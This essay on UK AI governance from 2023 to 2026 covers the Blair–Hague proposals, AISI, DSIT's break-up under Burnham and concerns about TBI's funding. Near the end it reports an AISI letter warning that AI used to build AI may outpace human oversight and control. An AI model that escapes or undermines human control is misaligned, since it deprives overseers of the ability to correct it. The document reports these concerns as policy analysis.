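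| Hiring freedom | The taskforce builds its own team | It recruited outside researchers, under DSIT's usual conflict-of-interest policy | Weak: the April plan already involved outside experts |
| Funding | An urgent review of the £100 million | Ministers extended the funding to the end of the decade | Possible, but no document makes the link |
| Legal freedoms | Vaccine Taskforce-level freedoms and protection from Treasury processes | The taskforce stayed under normal Treasury controls | None: the government did not adopt this |
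| AI Council | Dissolve it and seek more advice from technology companies | The Council last met on 21 June, and DSIT turned to individual experts | Weak: the decision probably came before the report |
| Office for AI | Scenario planning with every department and regular polls of experts | DSIT set up a central function to monitor AI risks by September 2023 | Weak: the two jobs only partly overlap |
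| Computing power | 30,000 AI chips for researchers, and a top-class supercomputer within a year | Planned investment rose from about £900 million to £1.5 billion, without the 30,000-chip target | Possible for the increase, but the programme came first |
| Sentinel | A well-funded, independent laboratory that grows into an international regulator | AISI tested models inside DSIT, with voluntary access and no regulatory powers | Possible: the purpose is similar, but others had proposed state testing |

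The government followed Blair and Hague's recommendations most closely when it was already moving towards similar policies, and it declined those that would have reduced the Treasury's control.

### An author inside the department

The best evidence that the February report's ideas reached government is that one of its co-authors went to work there. In his newsletter, *S&T*, Phillips named Nitarshan Rajkumar as a co-author. Rajkumar was the only frontier AI researcher Hogarth found at DSIT in June. By Hogarth's account, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, had recruited Rajkumar, who paused his doctorate to join the department in April.

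The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar* credits Rajkumar with co-founding AISI and co-creating both the summit and the UK's supercomputing programme. When he left the civil service in August 2024, UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) quoted Hogarth as saying that he "did an extraordinary amount to make the AI Safety Institute happen". Clifford thought few people deserved more credit for the state's new AI expertise.

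The dates limit what he can have influenced. Ministers announced the taskforce and the Budget money for computing in March, before he arrived. He could have shaped the summit, AISI and the later growth in computing power. UKTN reported that he had advised DSIT and its predecessor for two years, which would put him in government when he worked on the February report. But Hogarth's date is probably right, because it is more specific and Hogarth gave it only five months after the event.

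Even so, Rajkumar's influence is not quite the same as the report's. He had been an AI researcher at Mila, the Montreal institute, and may have held the same views even if he had not worked on the report for Blair and Hague. That work could have brought him to Donelan's attention, but neither Hogarth nor UKTN says that it did. He was also not one of the four authors Blair and Hague credited in June, when they proposed Sentinel.

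James Phillips, who worked on both reports, had earlier worked at Number 10 under Boris Johnson. That explains how the proposals came to draw on experience of the pandemic, but it does not show that they went on to influence the government.

### Others with the same ideas

The AI Council, which Blair and Hague wanted to dissolve, made some of the same recommendations before they did. Its memo on large language models reached ministers two months before the February report. In April 2023 Lawrence and colleagues, writing for a group of Council members, called for a national "proving ground" to assess foundation models before deployment. They also wanted closer work with allies and places to test models for national security purposes. Their briefing came out about two months before the Sentinel proposal and described much of what AISI later did.

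The case that the February report influenced the original taskforce is somewhat stronger. Blair and Hague had praised the Vaccine Taskforce and called for sovereign AI, starting with government purchases from British firms. Within weeks, ministers announced a taskforce modelled on the vaccine one, and in April they said it would build sovereign capability and use public purchasing to encourage domestic innovation. These plans closely resemble the report's proposals, but ministers already had the Council's memo, and the Vaccine Taskforce was such a well-known success that nobody in Whitehall needed a think tank to suggest copying it.

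Some people were also talking to everyone involved. Marc Warner of Faculty, the Council member whom Blair and Hague had consulted, helped prepare the Council's briefing and, in the government's April press release, welcomed the £100 million. So few people in Britain were advising on frontier AI that similar proposals could have come out of the same conversations without one document influencing another.

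Sunak also had his own advisers. Clifford, who chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, began advising on the taskforce in April and later became vice-chair of its advisory board. The Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete* describes de Zoete as the prime minister's AI adviser until July 2024 and as the leader of the work on the summit and on setting up AISI. This biography and Rajkumar's each give their subject a founding role, which is plausible if one man worked for the prime minister and the other for the technology secretary. De Zoete's position shows that Sunak could get advice on AI inside Number 10 without the joint team that Blair and Hague proposed.

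The AI companies helped determine how far AISI's testing could go, because it could not test unreleased models without their consent. The leaders of DeepMind and OpenAI publicly welcomed the institute. The companies had good reason to prefer a technically competent tester with no power to block their products, though this does not show that the idea came from them.

Sunak was interested in AI before either report was published. Blair and Hague noted that he had announced a scheme in November 2022 to recruit young AI talent, and that he had "rightly begun" the international conversation about regulation before they published in June. Hogarth wrote that Sunak and Donelan decided to turn the taskforce into a long-term institute after the summit demonstrations, once the companies had agreed to testing.

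Hogarth did not mention Blair, Hague or their institute in his first, third or fourth progress report, although he thanked several other people by name. The omission is only weak evidence against their influence, since an official working for a Conservative government had little reason to credit a former Labour prime minister.

The Tony Blair Institute's own staff did not claim much influence either. Macon-Cooney (2024) summarised the reports' programme in *Re-imagining the state*, nine months after the June publication, and took no credit for the taskforce or AISI. The professional biography of Kevin Zandermann, who contributed to the June report, describes the report as "influential" but does not name a decision that it changed.

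## From a department back to the centre, 2024 to 2026

When Keir Starmer's Labour government took office in July 2024, it kept AI strategy and AISI in DSIT. It also moved the Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds online public services, from the Cabinet Office to DSIT, enlarging the department and taking technology out of the centre of government. In February 2025 ministers renamed AISI the AI Security Institute to signal more attention to crime and national security.

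Starmer still wanted advice on AI inside Number 10. His first adviser was Matt Clifford, who had represented Sunak in preparations for the Bletchley summit and later wrote Labour's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, took over in August 2025. According to the government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), Leung reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary and split her time between Number 10 and AISI. Ian Hogarth had the same two reporting lines in 2023. Leung's appointment also gave AISI a regular presence in Downing Street without a reorganisation.

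The Spectator's *Is Keir Starmer prepared for the AI-pocalypse?* (2026) reports that an audit in early 2026 found the government had already delivered 75 per cent of the action plan's proposals. This suggests that a department could carry out an AI plan when the prime minister supported it, although the figure doesn't measure how much each proposal achieved.

### What TBI and Hague asked for next

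TBI meanwhile turned to how the whole state should use AI. In 2024 it published *Governing in the Age of AI*, by Macon-Cooney, Kakkad and colleagues, with the AI company Faculty. In January 2026 it called for "AI-era public-service reform" in a paper with a foreword by David Blunkett and John Reid, both former members of Blair's cabinets (Tony Blair Institute, 2026).

The institute also lowered its hopes for British AI development. In February 2023, Blair and Hague had wanted the state to start building its own general-purpose systems. Jakob Mökander, the institute's director of science and technology policy, later thought Britain had little chance of competing with the United States and China and should aim to lead in adoption, according to Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK’s ‘superpower’ ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute*. An article in *Reimagined State*, a collection of the institute's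 work on government, proposes a national open-source AI laboratory instead of a British ChatGPT.

Hague continued to argue for new institutions. In June 2025 he wrote the foreword to a plan by Policy Exchange, a centre-right think tank, for an Office for Superintelligence. City AM's *Government urged to add AI minister to every department* compared the proposed office to the Office for Budget Responsibility, the independent watchdog for the public finances. The new office would advise public bodies and audit how well prepared the government was. Policy Exchange also wanted an AI minister in every department, who would all sit on a "superintelligence council" that would maintain rolling five-year and ten-year plans.

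The June 2023 report left the prime minister to judge the taskforce's priorities, a gap that an independent auditor would have filled. But the plan spread responsibility for AI across the government and did not call for DSIT's abolition. Kanishka Narayan, then a Labour MP and later the AI minister, endorsed the plan.

### The July 2026 reorganisation

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT within days. In a fact sheet called *Machinery of Government changes*, the government announced an Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (OPMC). It would house Number 10, a second prime ministerial office in Manchester and the core functions of the Cabinet Office.

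The government took longer to decide who would get the rest of DSIT. In August Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, complained that ministers had not confirmed media reports, according to Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026). In September three ministers set out the division in a letter. Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, reported that they had still not assigned a "small number of policy areas" and that some staff did not know where they would work.

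| New home | Main responsibilities |
|---|---|
| OPMC | AI strategy, AISI and the use of AI in the civil service |
| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | Science, AI investment and infrastructure, semiconductors, quantum technology and robotics |
| Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | GDS, cyber security, broadband, digital skills and online safety |
| Prime minister's office and Treasury, jointly | The AI Economics Institute |

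Official documents differ on which body AISI belongs to. The fact sheet of 22 July assigned it to the Cabinet Office, while a press release two days later, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, named the OPMC. AISI's website still described it as part of DSIT in late November. The OPMC is the best answer because the ministers' September letter, the most detailed account of the division, put AISI there. The two July descriptions are also compatible, because the OPMC contains the core of the Cabinet Office.

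The OPMC also houses a new AI Taskforce, chaired by Patrick Vallance, who reports directly to Burnham. Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, had run Boris Johnson's short-lived science strategy office in the Cabinet Office and had most recently been a minister in DSIT. Narayan leads the taskforce, attends Cabinet without being a full member, and works jointly for the centre and the business department. The taskforce reports to Narayan and to Antonia Romeo, who as Cabinet Secretary is the country's most senior civil servant.

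### How close it came to the 2023 proposals

The government's explanation of the taskforce closely resembled Blair and Hague's reasoning. It cited the Vaccine Taskforce as proof of what "an empowered unit, with clear accountability to the Prime Minister" could do. The OPMC is also closer to the unit spanning Number 10 and the Cabinet Office that they proposed in February 2023 than to the joint team with DSIT that they proposed in June.

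In 2023 the institute asked for a single lead who reported to the prime minister and recruited the team. The 2026 arrangement is weaker. Vallance has access to the prime minister, but the staff answer to Romeo and Narayan. If Vallance, as chair, disagrees with Narayan, the minister, about what the taskforce should do, he has to persuade Narayan or take the matter to Burnham. Vallance also chairs a scheme to develop the area between Oxford and Cambridge.

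The taskforces' remits also differ. Blair and Hague wanted theirs to develop safe AI and get the technology used for the public good. Burnham's began with growth, public services and AI adoption, while AISI kept the safety research. Burnham also set up his central unit while abolishing DSIT, the department Blair and Hague had wanted theirs to work with.

The government claimed in July that AI would be at the very centre of government "for the first time". Responsibility for AI strategy had moved, but Hogarth had reported to the prime minister in 2023, and Sunak and Starmer both had AI advisers in Number 10.

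### Did TBI cause it?

Neither July announcement mentions TBI, and the similarities have other likely explanations. Sunak's ministers had already copied the Vaccine Taskforce. Vallance had been involved in that taskforce as chief scientific adviser, although the press release overstated his role by saying he led it, when Kate Bingham did.

Burnham was also willing to reject TBI's advice. The week he broke up DSIT, he also scrapped the government's digital identity scheme (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). Blair and Hague had recommended digital identity in their first report, and TBI was still promoting it in 2026.

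The overall structure looks more like the one recommended by the Institute for Government's 2024 inquiry than like TBI's earlier proposals. The inquiry recommended combining Number 10 and much of the Cabinet Office in a Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, with a senior first secretary of state to drive the government's priorities. Burnham created an office with nearly the same name and put Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State, in it. He did not follow the whole plan, which included a separate Department for the Civil Service, and the resemblance doesn't prove that the inquiry persuaded him.

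TBI's influence is more plausible on the taskforce's remit. By 2025 it was arguing that adoption was Britain's best hope, and it had access to ministers working on the subject. Even there it was one of many arguing for adoption, since Starmer's action plan had already made it a government priority.

### TBI's funding and access

That access has drawn criticism, mainly because of who funds the institute. *Government deletes record of Tony Blair meeting after Democracy for Sale questions* (Corderoy and Geoghegan, 2026) reports that TBI has received hundreds of millions of pounds from Larry Ellison, the American billionaire who co-founded Oracle. Oracle sells databases and cloud computing to governments, and TBI advises governments to use more technology.

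The funding does not show that Ellison shaped any particular recommendation. The possible conflict of interest is most serious when TBI advises on AI adoption or public data, because a supplier could gain from the advice. It matters much less when TBI advises on whether a taskforce should report to the prime minister.

In February 2026 the Treasury brought in a group of outsiders to advise departments on using AI more widely. Civil Service World's *Treasury calls in private sector to help departments scale up AI use* reported that the first meeting was understood to have included Laura Gilbert of TBI, Paul Maltby of Faculty and Nicola Hodson of IBM. The group's work was to inform plans for efficiency savings before the next spending review. Donald Campbell, a campaigner quoted in Briefly's *Treasury calls in Blair thinktank to advise on using AI*, said the potential conflict of interest was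 "blindingly obvious to everyone else".

James Murray, the Treasury minister who chaired the meeting, replied that the group would give the government "hard truths on our approach to AI" and advise on where to invest. The Treasury added that it was committed to working with the private sector to make public services more efficient. Both replies were about why the advice was useful, and officials do need to hear from people who have built and sold these systems. But neither reply addressed the objection that the advisers, or their funders, might profit from the advice.

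Corderoy and Geoghegan also found problems in the official record of ministers' meetings with Blair. In June 2025 Blair met Shabana Mahmood, then justice secretary. The Ministry of Justice first listed the meeting as official business, then removed it after the journalists asked questions, saying the meeting had been party-political and was listed by mistake. A month after the meeting, the ministry quoted TBI in a press release about using AI to prevent violence in prisons. The ministry holds no record of the conversation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the meeting and the press release were connected. Blair also met two successive foreign secretaries about Gaza and the Middle East. The Foreign Office failed to declare one of these meetings and called the omission an administrative error.

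These cases show that Blair could reach senior ministers privately, but none of them is evidence that he discussed the reorganisation.

Similar concerns have arisen about the prime minister's own advisers. Clifford accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic, a leading AI company, and planned to keep chairing the publicly funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In a published letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to it. The tours of duty that Blair and Hague proposed in 2023 would have made such moves more common.

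### Should the centre run AI policy?

The best argument for centralising is that a unit in the prime minister's office has more authority than a technology department, which can only ask other departments to cooperate. If a department refuses, the unit can take the matter to the prime minister. In Burnham's version, the taskforce can also go to Romeo, whose opinion matters to the officials who run departments, so this second reporting line may be useful in ordinary disputes.

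Another advantage is speed, because experts who work near the prime minister can give a warning without first taking it through a department and its secretary of state. This matters more for AI than for most policy areas because the technology can change a great deal within a year.

The Institute for Government had wanted a stronger centre but opposed the break-up. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop conceded that the department had struggled for influence at first. But she thought it had just recovered from the upheaval of its creation, and that Burnham should have given it the backing it needed.

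Her main objection was that responsibility now lies in three places, all with wider briefs than DSIT's. Narayan works for two departments, and neither has GDS or the government's AI incubator, which builds AI tools for public services. The taskforce is responsible for spreading AI through the public sector, but many of the people who could build the tools work for the culture department. Rachel Coldicutt, a technology consultant quoted by Ball, expected people in technology policy to have to talk to three times as many officials as before.

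This is a strong objection to breaking up DSIT but a weaker one to centralising, because Burnham could have moved AI strategy and AISI to the OPMC and left the rest of the department alone. The government argued in its fact sheet that technology underpins every industry and public service and so should not be treated as a separate sector. That is a reason to spread expertise across government, and it fits poorly with gathering AI strategy in one office.

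Dunlop also warned that new computer systems, pay adjustments and lost working time can bring the cost of a reorganisation to hundreds of millions of pounds. A lasting improvement could justify that, but British governments often reorganise departments, and DSIT existed for less than three and a half years. One consultant told Ball in July that he had given up on getting any work done before September or October, and the ministers' September letter suggests his estimate was about right.

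The two sides draw opposite lessons from the history of GDS. Dunlop pointed out that it struggled to modernise government from the Cabinet Office, so a central location does not guarantee results. Ball argued that its early successes after 2011 depended on the Cabinet Office's power to push reluctant departments to cooperate. Both accounts are plausible if that power came from ministers who were willing to use it and faded when they turned to other matters. In that case, the AI Taskforce will depend heavily on Burnham's continued interest, as Johnson's science bodies depended on Johnson's.

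### The first four months

The new arrangement lost its full-time adviser in September, when Leung gave up the posts of prime minister's adviser and AISI chief technology officer because of personal circumstances. She became AISI's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026), and the government promised to name a new prime ministerial adviser "in due course". Her new roles kept some of her experience available, but the July plan had relied on an adviser to support the taskforce, and losing one technical expert matters more in a centre with few of them than in a large department.

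On 12 October the centre announced its first substantial package on AI security, set out in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Ministers extended two pilots that had used AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government computer systems. They also began planning for emergencies caused by AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision, and promised to look at how organisations could report near misses.

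The Cabinet Office issued the package jointly with AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture department, so it could evidently get separate bodies to work together within three months of the break-up. But some of that coordination would have been easier before July, when DSIT was responsible for both AI and cyber security policy. Much of the package also consisted of promises to examine problems.

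The move gave AISI no new powers over companies. On the same day, AISI said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026) that it was not trying to impose requirements on developers and wanted to help them agree on good practice. In September, Narayan had told another Commons committee in a letter that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

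The best evidence for the value of access to the prime minister is de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which the two AISI directors wrote on Sunday 29 November. Henry de Zoete had been Sunak's AI adviser. The directors warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without people. But they thought that, if nothing changed, AI might improve faster than people's "ability to oversee and control" it.

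According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the letter also described "significant limitations" in the methods developers use to keep their systems safe, and the directors saw no reliable evidence that these methods would be adequate for much more capable systems.

Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day and published it that afternoon. He called for international agreement on four principles: human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI when it led the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also recorded £500 million in the Budget to test advanced AI, improve cyber defences and protect public services.

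A prime minister rarely responds so fully to a technical warning within a day, but the letter was not the only reason. Burnham said he had taken considerable advice beforehand and had been talking to AISI, the AI companies and other leaders, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He also credited Sunak with founding AISI. AISI had earned its reputation inside DSIT, where it became the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, according to *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026). Being closer to Number 10 may have helped AISI get a hearing, but Leung had provided a similar connection under Starmer.

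Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. The taskforce can draw up a strategy and press departments to follow it, but it needs a committee of ministers to bind them. In February 2023, Blair and Hague had wanted their central unit to serve such a committee. The Burnham government added the committee four months after it set up the taskforce.
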